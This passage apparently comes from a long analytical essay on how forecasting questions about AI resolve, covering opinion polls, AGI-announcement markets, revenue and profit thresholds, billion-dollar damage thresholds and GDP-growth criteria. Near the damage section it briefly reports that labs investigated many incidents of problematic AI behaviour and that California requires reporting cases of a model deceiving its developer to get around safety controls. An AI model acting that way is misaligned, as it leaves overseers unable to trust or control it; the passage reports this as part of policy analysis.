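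Offering a middle option also affects poll results. Gallup (2026) lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, and 52% chose this, leaving only 9% who thought it did more good. Where people live matters at least as much, since Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 59% of people surveyed around the world in 2025 saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services.

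Comparisons over time are safest when a pollster repeats the same question. In both August 2025 and January 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. The positive share fell from 32% in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 26% in *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), slightly more than sampling error would easily explain. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI offer only a snapshot, which leaves question writers with few long series to choose from.

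Adding a question to a long-running survey can look like a change in opinion. Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans' fears twelve times. In April 2026, 51.9% of respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third among all fears, and 49.7% feared its effects on the economy, which ranked seventh. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, published by the Greek news site Gazzetta, reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time. But this was the first year in which the researchers asked specifically about AI. The answer to a forecasting question on whether AI would "enter the top ten" would have depended mainly on whether they decided to ask about it.

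Small drafting errors can also make a question ambiguous. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* requires the share of people who think AI does more good than harm to be higher than in 2024, when it was 13%, but then gives the threshold as "13% or higher". A result of exactly 13% would have met theecond condition but not the first. Gallup reported 9%, so the resolver did not have to choose between them.

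### Asking a crowd whether AGI has arrived

A poll can also let future voters decide what a term means. The creator of Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* promised to ask Manifold's users at the start of every year whether AGI existed in the previous year. The market resolves to the first year for which more than half say Yes. The creator explains that people have proposed many criteria for AGI and nobody knows which ones others will eventually agree on.

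Resolving a market by vote avoids the obsolete clauses in Metaculus' checklists, because voters in 2030 can ignore a requirement about an Atari game. But voters may raise their standards as AI improves. Suppose people in 2025 would have called a system AGI if it could do most office work. By the time such a system exists, they may have noticed that it can't run a company, and they may vote No. The market would then record a later date for AGI than it would have under their 2025 standard.

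The voters are also a small and unusual group, and some may hold shares whose value depends on the result. The rules exclude results that come from bots, hacking or manipulation, but they don't exclude votes from traders who have sincerely convinced themselves of the answer that profits them. On 20 April 2025, traders gave 2025 a 17% chance and 2026 a 7% chance, though only five people had traded.

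The market also depends on someone holding the vote. When the poll about 2024 was due, the creator was taking a break from the site, and another user set up a replacement. If nobody had, this would have opened a trivial pathway, because the market can't resolve to a year without a poll. The Forecasting Research Institute's question on when most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists also depends on a poll, but has a professional organisation to run it.

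Another Manifold market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, uses several predictions from the AI Futures Project's scenario but does not include even a vote. One prediction, labelled "mainstream narrative shift", is that people in general will have stopped suspecting that the excitement about AI might pass and accepted AI as "the next big thing". Traders gave it a 62% chance on 7 March 2026.

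The line describes a mood well in the scenario, but a resolver needs to know whose narrative counts and how to measure it. Traders asked about other items in the market, and the creator explained how he would measure the leading company's revenue and what it would take for AI to do everything that a computer science degree teaches, but he didn't explain how he would judge the narrative. Someone could reasonably cite the 64% of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast as evidence for Yes, since people rarely fear the speed of something they expect to blow over. It would also be reasonable to argue that the narrative had already changed by the time the scenario came out in April 2025.

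### When a company says it has AGI

Company announcements are much easier to check than the public mood, so they suit real-money exchanges. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet, shows the terms of a Kalshi contract. The contract pays out if any company officially announces, after the market opened and before the deadline, that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. The announcement must use the full term or the abbreviation, and descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't qualify. On 8 June 2026, prices implied a 64% chance before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

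These percentages are high partly because an announcement from almost any company counts. A private firm qualifies if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the major news organisations listed in the contract have covered it. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of declaring AGI before 2029, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A trader could therefore agree with the market price while thinking that any particular company probably won't declare AGI, and that a company that did would be wrong.

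A narrower Kalshi contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source for settlement. On 3 April 2026, the odds of an announcement were 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Polymarket's version for 2025 required OpenAI or an official representative to announce that it had created an AGI, and allowed a consensus of credible reporting as a second source. Traders exchanged about $358,000, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows late trades in Yes shares at a tenth of a cent. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of an announcement in the following year at 11% to 15%.

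Strict wording matters because executives often come close to claiming they have AGI. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Traders in Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* bought and sold heavily in response, and one asked who would resolve the market if its creator deleted their account. Kalshi's terms would exclude the remark because Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, not that it had built it.

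Even when a question's terms are careful, a company still has its own reasons to announce AGI or keep quiet. An announcement would bring publicity and might help attract investors and staff. It could also bring regulators, lawsuits and mockery if the system then failed at ordinary office work. Some companies avoid the term "AGI". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he dislikes it and prefers "powerful AI". If Anthropic built a system that everybody else called AGI, the Kalshi contract would stay at No until some company used the word.

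OpenAI had a further financial motive. For years, declaring AGI had contractual consequences under its partnership with Microsoft, and these were at one point reportedly tied to a profit test. Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, reports that the AGI agreement had ended by late April 2026. If so, the chance of an AGI announcement may have changed that month for reasons unrelated to what OpenAI's models can do.

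Some questions require both the technology and a public announcement. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* resolves Yes only if someone creates an AGI and publicly announces it before the deadline. False claims do not count, at least if the resolver checks them, but the question would resolve No if a lab built an AGI and kept it secret.

AI Digest's 2025 survey had a related problem with OpenAI's risk ratings. One question asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a "High" rating for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its rating system, so AI Digest had to leave the question unanswered, regardless of whether models became dangerously persuasive that year.

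OpenAI also sets public goals for itself. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026, that it had met the first goal. The company had chosen the target, decided what would count as meeting it and judged the result, three roles that a forecasting platform would try to separate.

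Two months later, the company published figures on its agents' performance in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Interns vary in ability, so these figures don't settle whether the agents are equivalent to one. A human intern who failed at more than half of all half-day tasks might still keep the job, especially in the first month, but an employer would have to check the work.

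None of the AGI contracts would pay out on this statement, because OpenAI did not say it had AGI. The statement is still better evidence about transformative AI than a bare declaration would be. AI that can do scientific research on its own features prominently in Karnofsky's definition, and a doubling of the success rate in seven months is directly relevant to how soon such AI might arrive.

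## Thresholds in dollars

It is harder for a company to invent sales than to claim that it has AGI. Businesses already record their revenue, listed companies publish audited accounts, and dollar figures allow comparison between products as different as chatbot subscriptions and cars. A threshold such as "at least $100 billion" therefore seems to require no judgement.

Dollar figures can measure different things. Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. A company's value depends on the profits investors expect. Investment is spending on chips, data centres and research in the hope of later sales, and damage is what people lose when something goes wrong. A company can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion but an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum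 with record $10b quarter*.

### Revenue and benefit

Suppose a firm pays an AI company $10 each for 1,000 contract reviews, or $10,000 in all. The price then falls to $1, and the firm orders 5,000 reviews for $5,000. The AI company's revenue from the firm has halved, although the firm uses the product five times as much.

The firm saves $9 on each of the original 1,000 reviews, or $9,000. The other 4,000 must each be worth between $1 and $10 to the firm, because it buys them at $1 but didn't at $10. If their values are spread evenly across that range, the firm gains an average of $4.50 on each, or $18,000. Its total gain is $27,000, while revenue from the reviews has fallen by $5,000.

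Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. At the start of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $30 billion a year worldwide, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

AI companies often cut prices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. After a cut of that size, customers have to buy two-thirds more tasks to keep revenue level.

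Free use adds to a company's costs but not to its revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent up to $640 million on free access to its Claude models in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, may bring their developers no revenue. A hospital that uses one might pay only for hardware and electricity.

Revenue can also overstate the benefit. A manager may buy 1,000 subscriptions that the staff hardly use, or two opposing law firms may spend heavily on AI to send each other more documents, without either gaining an advantage. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

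Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, would rather count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's lower prices are increasing its share of tokens even though Anthropic has higher sales. Khosla has money at stake in that comparison, but the contract reviews show why he has a point. However, tokens are also a poor measure of benefit, because one model may use ten times as many as another to reach the same answer.

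Low revenue is weak evidence that AI does little. Very high revenue is better evidence that it does a lot, because customers are unlikely to keep paying trillions of dollars a year for something useless. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive, but it implies that within about six years, either revenue growth must slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

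Revenue may also help predict what AI will be able to do. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) treats it as one of two new indicators of how close AI is to automating programming, but prefers the other, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

### AI Digest's revenue question

In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked respondents to predict the sum of the annualised revenues that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have publicly reported by the end of the year. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) lists baseline figures of $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of that year and $0.1 billion for xAI in November, which add up to $4.7 billion.

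The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Metaculus ran a copy of the question, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). When seven people had forecast, their median was $15.7 billion, and they collectively gave a 25% chance of a sum above $29.8 billion.

People in the industry made a similar mistake about 2026. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* reports the answers of more than 300 people, mainly founders of AI companies, at a conference in late 2025. Their median estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $30 billion, but it had already reached about $50 billion by the end of September that year.

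Ajeya Cotra forecast $17 billion for the 2025 question and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" it. She had started from a baseline of about $4.5 billion, and by AI Digest's count the total had grown almost sevenfold, to about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the baseline was too low, since she had heard elsewhere that AI revenue was growing three- or fourfold a year. A friend looked into it and put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI gets the same total by adding $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic. AI Digest's figure for OpenAI was four months old, a significant lag for a company growing so quickly.

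Cotra's forecast was about 3.8 times the baseline. If she had applied the same multiple to the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion, she would have forecast about $24 billion and fallen short by 21% instead of 44%. So the starting figure accounts for about half of her miss, but for less of the typical forecaster's. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected baseline gives only $19.2 billion.

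Cotra had also misread the question as being about total revenue in 2025, which came close to her forecast of $17 billion. A company's accounts show recognised revenue, which is the revenue from what it delivered during a period. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026), but its annualised revenue had reached $9 billion by December. Lee (2025), in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, wrote that OpenAI expected a little over $13 billion for the calendar year. On those figures, the two companies' recognised revenue was roughly $18 billion, so the median forecast of $16 billion would have looked very good if the question had been about recognised revenue.

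The size of the gap depends on growth. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor g over a year, the annualised figure at the end of the year is

g × ln g / (g − 1)

times the total for the year. For a company that grows by 5%, the two figures differ by only about 2%. When revenue grows 4.8-fold, as Epoch AI calculates for 2025, the annualised figure is about twice the total.

Companies can also annualise revenue in different ways. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription revenue by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). If a customer ran one very large job during those 28 days, the annualised figure would count it 13 times.

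In 2025 xAI bought the social network X, whose advertising revenue had nothing to do with AI models. Counting that revenue would have raised the answer without anybody buying more AI, so AI Digest decided to settle the question with an estimate of xAI's revenue from AI alone.

### When two companies count the same dollar

On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. The difference came from accounting, not a fall in sales. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, and the two companies account differently for sales through partners.

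If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, which base the treatment on factors such as who controls the relationship with the customer.

Adding up the revenues of several companies can count the same payment twice when one company sells through another. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI company's product through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. If the AI company records $100 and the provider $20, their revenues add up to $120. If the provider records the full $100 and the AI company its $80 share, they add up to $180.

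Dubach (2026) estimates in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* that AI revenue from businesses worldwide, without double counting, is between $63 billion and $73 billion. The research firm Gartner's headline figure for the AI market is $1,478 billion, which also covers hardware such as servers and smartphones. A question about "the size of the AI market" that doesn't name a source could resolve either way at almost any threshold between those figures.

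The AI Futures Project and AI Digest included revenue again in their 2026 survey. At the start of the year, Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times $30.5 billion. By August, according to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $105 billion.

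The latest figures suggest that the result will be higher than Cotra's median. OpenAI's $50 billion at the end of September and Anthropic's $65 billion in July already add up to $115 billion. If OpenAI's partner sales are counted the way Anthropic counts its own, the total is $135 billion. The answer to a yes/no question with a threshold of $125 billion would have depended on which method was used.

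One item in Manifold's market on the predictions of *AI 2027* is whether the leading American AI company will have annual revenue above $45 billion in 2026. A trader asked whether this meant total revenue for the year or the annualised figure at the end of the year, and in October 2025 the market's creator chose the total.

The answer now depends mainly on which company is "leading". Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needs less than $12 billion in the last quarter to reach the threshold. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). OpenAI had revenue of about $22.4 billion in the same nine months and would need slightly more than that in the last quarter alone. If the leader were a division of a larger company, such as Google's AI business, the question's creator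 would rely on internal revenue reports, which outsiders may never see.

### The $100 billion profit test

Perhaps the best-known dollar threshold for AGI comes from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on the threshold the year before. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

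The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had one. Without a stricter test, the board could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models by announcing AGI early. Under the profit test, Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI's technology could at least repay its investors.

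A test like this can suit a contract even if it has little to do with intelligence. The two companies needed a rule that would divide the money as they intended and that a court could apply. Even so, the word "could" meant someone would have to estimate future profits.

The test is much less useful as a definition of AGI. Apple earned more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, largely from phones. An AI company might do the same with a popular assistant that couldn't replace most workers. Several companies might also build AGI at about the same time and undercut one another until prices barely covered the cost of running it. Their customers would receive most of the benefit, and the companies might never make $100 billion each.

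A growing AI company may also spend everything it earns on its next model. OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue rose by nearly half.

Profit also depends heavily on what accountants include. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives several figures for the first half of 2026, which Financial Express reports:

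| Measure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.6 billion |
| Adjusted net result | +$2.7 billion |

Most of the net loss came from a $72.4 billion non-cash charge. Anthropic had issued financial instruments that investors could convert into shares, and it recorded a loss on them as the company's value rose. A question about whether Anthropic would "make a profit" in that half-year, with no definition of profit, would have had two defensible answers.

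In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights last until the panel's verdict, but its rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032 even if AGI comes first. A panel can examine what a system does instead of how much money it makes, but the announcement didn't say what standard the experts would apply.

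Miller reported that the AGI agreement had ended by late April 2026, so the profit test and the panel probably have no contractual role in late 2026. Forecasters can still use the $100 billion figure as a milestone for OpenAI's finances.

### A bet on a market crash

In 2025, two users of an online forum made a public bet on whether the AI market would crash. The one who expected a crash thought that AI companies were spending too much on data centres while their products were becoming interchangeable. He thought the crash would most plausibly come from investors, and that companies might keep most of their subscription revenue. But the bet's criteria implied that AI companies' revenue would have to fall by at least half for him to win. Another user pointed out that he wouldn't win the bet in the scenario he considered most likely.

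He replied that the revenue criteria were "rather indirect" and came from a compromise. He had wanted to use investment, such as the number of venture-capital deals in AI, or a fall in Anthropic's valuation to below $30 billion. His opponent wanted to avoid measures that might fall because of interest rates, tariffs or a general stock-market slump.

They found problems with every alternative. A private company gets a new valuation when it sells shares, but its executives may refuse to sell at a lower price, so a crash might never show up in the valuation. A threshold for the size of a company's next funding round could falsely indicate a crash, since a healthy company might raise a small extra sum. They also considered the share of AI start-ups at Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, but its summer 2025 intake would have been too early to reflect a later crash.

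The pessimist had also asked for high odds, which gave his opponent a reason to insist on strict criteria. Suppose the pessimist thought a crash was 30% likely and that only a quarter of crashes would halve revenue. If he won only when revenue halved, he would put his chance of winning at 7.5% and need odds of more than 12 to 1 to expect a profit. If any crash counted, he would only need odds better than 7 to 3.

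AI companies' revenue and value have since risen sharply. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day on the stock market. Metaculus asked in which year OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would first be worth at least $1 trillion. Based on these figures, the answer appears to be 2026.

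A high valuation reflects expectations, and different expectations can produce the same number. Investors might value a company at $1.8 trillion because they are confident it will become as profitable as today's largest technology companies, or because they see a 10% chance that it will be worth $18 trillion and a 90% chance that it will fail. Politics can also change expectations about a company even when its models are no less capable. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Polymarket's odds that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83% within days, as Astral Codex Ten describes.

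Investment thresholds are easier to check, since large listed companies publish their capital spending. Lee predicted that Big Tech's capital spending would exceed $500 billion in 2026, and Dubach, writing in May, put the year's figure for the largest cloud companies at more than $690 billion. But spending usually peaks just before a crash, so a high figure is compatible with both a transformation and a bubble. Even a crash wouldn't show that AI had failed to matter, since Britain's railways went on to transform the country after their shares collapsed in the late 1840s.

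### A billion dollars of damage

California and New York both use a threshold of $1 billion in their laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

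New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a similar threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These laws can work without an exact estimate of damage because they mostly concern risks. A developer has to consider whether its model could plausibly cause a disaster of about that size, and it makes little difference whether the figure is $0.9 billion or $1.1 billion. But to resolve a forecasting question about whether AI will have caused $1 billion in damage by 2030, someone needs a total for damage that has already happened.

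There is often no single agreed total for an incident's losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. If AI had written the update and a question had set a threshold of $1 billion, a resolver who counted all losses would have answered Yes, while one who counted only insured losses might have answered No. Estimates also tend to come from insurers, security firms or victims, who may each have reasons to give a high or a low figure.

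The resolver also has to decide how much of the damage to attribute to AI. Suppose criminals use AI in a cyberattack that causes $3 billion of damage, and without AI they would have caused $2.5 billion. The total easily passes the threshold, but AI added only $0.5 billion. California's phrase "materially contribute" avoids the need to divide the damage, since the full $3 billion can count if the model's contribution was important enough. Damage from the November 2026 outages would be even harder to attribute, because AI's only known link to them was finding flaws that organisations then rushed to patch.

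A rule about single incidents also leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 frauds of $200,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. And because the threshold is in dollars, the same flood or power cut counts for more in a rich city than in a poor one.

Near misses don't count toward a dollar threshold. Suppose an AI system attacks a power grid in a way that has a 50% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, but an engineer notices in time. The expected damage was $5 billion, but the recorded damage may be only the engineer's overtime pay. In September 2026, Mills mentioned an earlier Axios report that leading AI labs were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their systems had behaved in ways that reasonable researchers would call problematic. Such incidents could reveal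 a lot about the risk of a disaster even if their total cost was close to zero.

California's law requires developers to report some incidents even if they cause no damage, including certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A forecasting question could likewise be based on reported incidents, but the answer would depend on how thoroughly companies look for them.

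Question writers can also define impact without a dollar threshold. A question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* asks whether an AI-enabled cyberattack by a state will cause "significant disruption" to critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. In early 2026 the consensus forecast was 15%. The question can be resolved without adding up losses, but someone has to judge what is significant, and a brief power cut that costs little might qualify.

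### Choosing a level

A fixed dollar threshold becomes easier to reach as prices rise. With inflation of 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy only what $744 million buys today. If a question runs for more than a few years, its writer should therefore set the threshold in the dollars of a stated year and name a price index for converting later amounts.

Such details matter less when the quantity is growing fast. The difference between $50 billion and $70 billion changes the date on which OpenAI's revenue passes a given threshold by less than four months if revenue triples every year, but by almost two years if it grows by 20% a year. Questions with a fixed deadline are more sensitive to these details, because any disagreement about accounting can decide the answer when the total is close to the threshold.

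Writers can prevent most of these disagreements by naming the companies, saying whether revenue means recognised or annualised revenue, and stating how to treat mergers and sales through partners. Anthropic's listing makes this easier, because the company now has to publish regular accounts. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025), a question about 2027, is still difficult to resolve for DeepMind, because its owner, Google's parent company, doesn't report separate revenue for Google's AI models.

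That question also shows the risk of choosing a single threshold. When it opened in June 2025, $100 billion was many times the annual revenue of either OpenAI or Anthropic. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was already running at about $67 billion a year, up 47% in three months. A Yes now looks very likely, so the forecast provides little information about 2027.

Thresholds of $100 billion, $300 billion, $1 trillion, $3 trillion and $10 trillion would stay informative for longer. If revenue tripled every year, it would pass about one threshold a year, and the forecasts would show where people expected growth to slow. The lower thresholds measure commercial success. The highest is much closer to a sufficient condition for transformative AI, since You and Bye argue that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world. None is a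 necessary condition, because falling prices could keep revenue low however useful AI became.

Lower thresholds are more useful for questions about damage. AI incidents that cost $10 million are probably far more common than ones that cost $1 billion, so a question about the smaller sum would give forecasters some results to learn from before a disaster.

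## Economic growth and unemployment as measures of impact

If a bank buys software from an AI company, then dismisses half its clerks and lowers its loan rates, the AI company's revenue reflects only the sale. National statistics are supposed to cover the lost wages and cheaper loans too. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services an economy produces, and real GDP adjusts that figure for inflation. Many question writers treat a sudden jump in real GDP as the clearest sign that AI has transformed the world.

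### How much growth is enough

World output usually grows by about 3% a year. The highest annual growth in the six decades before 2022 was 6.6%, according to Metaculus' *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). The growth thresholds in forecasting questions about transformative AI are far higher.

Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) asks when world output will be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, uses the same threshold to define "explosive growth", which they describe as about ten times the growth rate typical of today's leading economies. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that such growth won't happen before 2043. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 84.4% chance of winning.

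The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 superforecasters and experts, used a lower threshold of 15%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August 2026 bet that also uses 15%, but for the United States alone. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly level recorded a year or more earlier. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so they need a 20% chance of winning to break even.

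Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* (2025) requires such growth in only one country. The country must have more than 2 million people and score above 0.80 on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. Seven people had traded on the question by August 2025, when the price implied a 26% chance.

Of these questions, only the one about a single developed country compares output with the year before instead of with the previous peak. Suppose a pandemic cuts a country's output from 100 to 80, and a year later output recovers to 104. Annual growth is 30%, but the country produces only 4% more than before the slump. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the United States, where output in the second quarter of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year earlier but only slightly above its level before the pandemic.

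The peak rule doesn't exclude every cause other than AI. American output was already at a record level when mobilisation for war raised it by almost 19% in 1942. In 2015 Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. Ireland easily meets Manifold's definition of a developed country, although the market's description calls such growth unprecedented among developed nations. The words "due to AI" would exclude a repeat of 2015. But if an AI company moved the rights to its models to Dublin, Irish GDP could jump because of AI with hardly any noticeable effect on people in Ireland.

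GDP per head also rises if deaths reduce the population by a larger percentage than output falls. If a catastrophe killed 20% of the population and cut output by 5%, output per head would be about 19% higher. The American bet's terms cover a related problem by having the bettors divide by the number of humans even if official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population.

### A label can change the forecast

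After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about "transformative AI", which it defined as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115% of the highest earlier full year. The definition doesn't actually require AI to have caused the growth. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the answers with those to a second question in the same survey, which asked about 15% growth without mentioning AI:

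| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | 15% growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI specialists | 15% | 5% |

The second figure is lower than the first in every group, though it should be at least as high, since the criterion is the same in both columns and the second allows 30 more years. The AI specialists, who numbered only 23, gave a probability three times as high when the question used the term "transformative AI". Many respondents were probably forecasting what the phrase meant to them and paying little attention to the definition.

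The survey also asked about AGI, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or AI that powers a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Taken at face value, their figures mean that if AGI arrived by 2070, there would be at most a 29% chance (3.8 divided by 13) that world output had ever grown by 15% in a year. They gave these answers between November 2022 and February 2023, when ChatGPT was new, so the probabilities are badly out of date. But they show that a forecaster can consider AGI several times as likely as fast growth.

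### Transformative AI in 2040, fast growth in 2059

Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) asks for the date directly. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises it as a question about AI that can speed up science and technology enough to fit decades of progress into years. Metaculus will resolve the question by its own wording, not this summary. If the summary is accurate, the question is about what AI can do for research, and the economy may take much longer to change.

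The forecasts are far apart:

| Date of forecast | Median for transformative AI | Median for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before late October 2025 | November 2039 | January 2052 |
| 29 October 2025 | May 2042 | January 2055 |
| 26 February 2026 | May 2040 | October 2059 |

The median dates for transformative AI and for 30% growth are 12 to 19 years apart, but this doesn't show that forecasters expect growth to take that long to follow, because the gap also depends on how likely growth is to follow at all. In the earliest of these forecasts, the community gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by November 2039 and a 75% chance by January 2060. Suppose 30% growth has a two-thirds chance of following exactly three years after transformative AI, and otherwise never happens. The chance that such growth has occurred then reaches 50% in January 2063, three years after the chance of transformative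 AI reaches 75%. The two medians would be 23 years apart, even though growth takes only three years whenever it does follow.

Other Metaculus forecasts suggest that something like this is happening. In late October 2025, the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) stood at 58% for growth of at least 30% in any of the following 15 years. On a related question, the median forecast was that world output would first be 25% above every earlier year only 3.4 years after AGI. So forecasters seem to think that explosive growth may well never come, but that if it does, it will come soon after AGI.

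The gap shows that the community doesn't regard 30% growth as a certain and immediate result of transformative AI. It supports few other conclusions, because different people answered the two questions. The gap also widened by almost seven years in four months, while the number of forecasters on the 30% growth question stayed at 114. In February 2022, the median forecast for 30% growth was 2127.

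### Why people use growth

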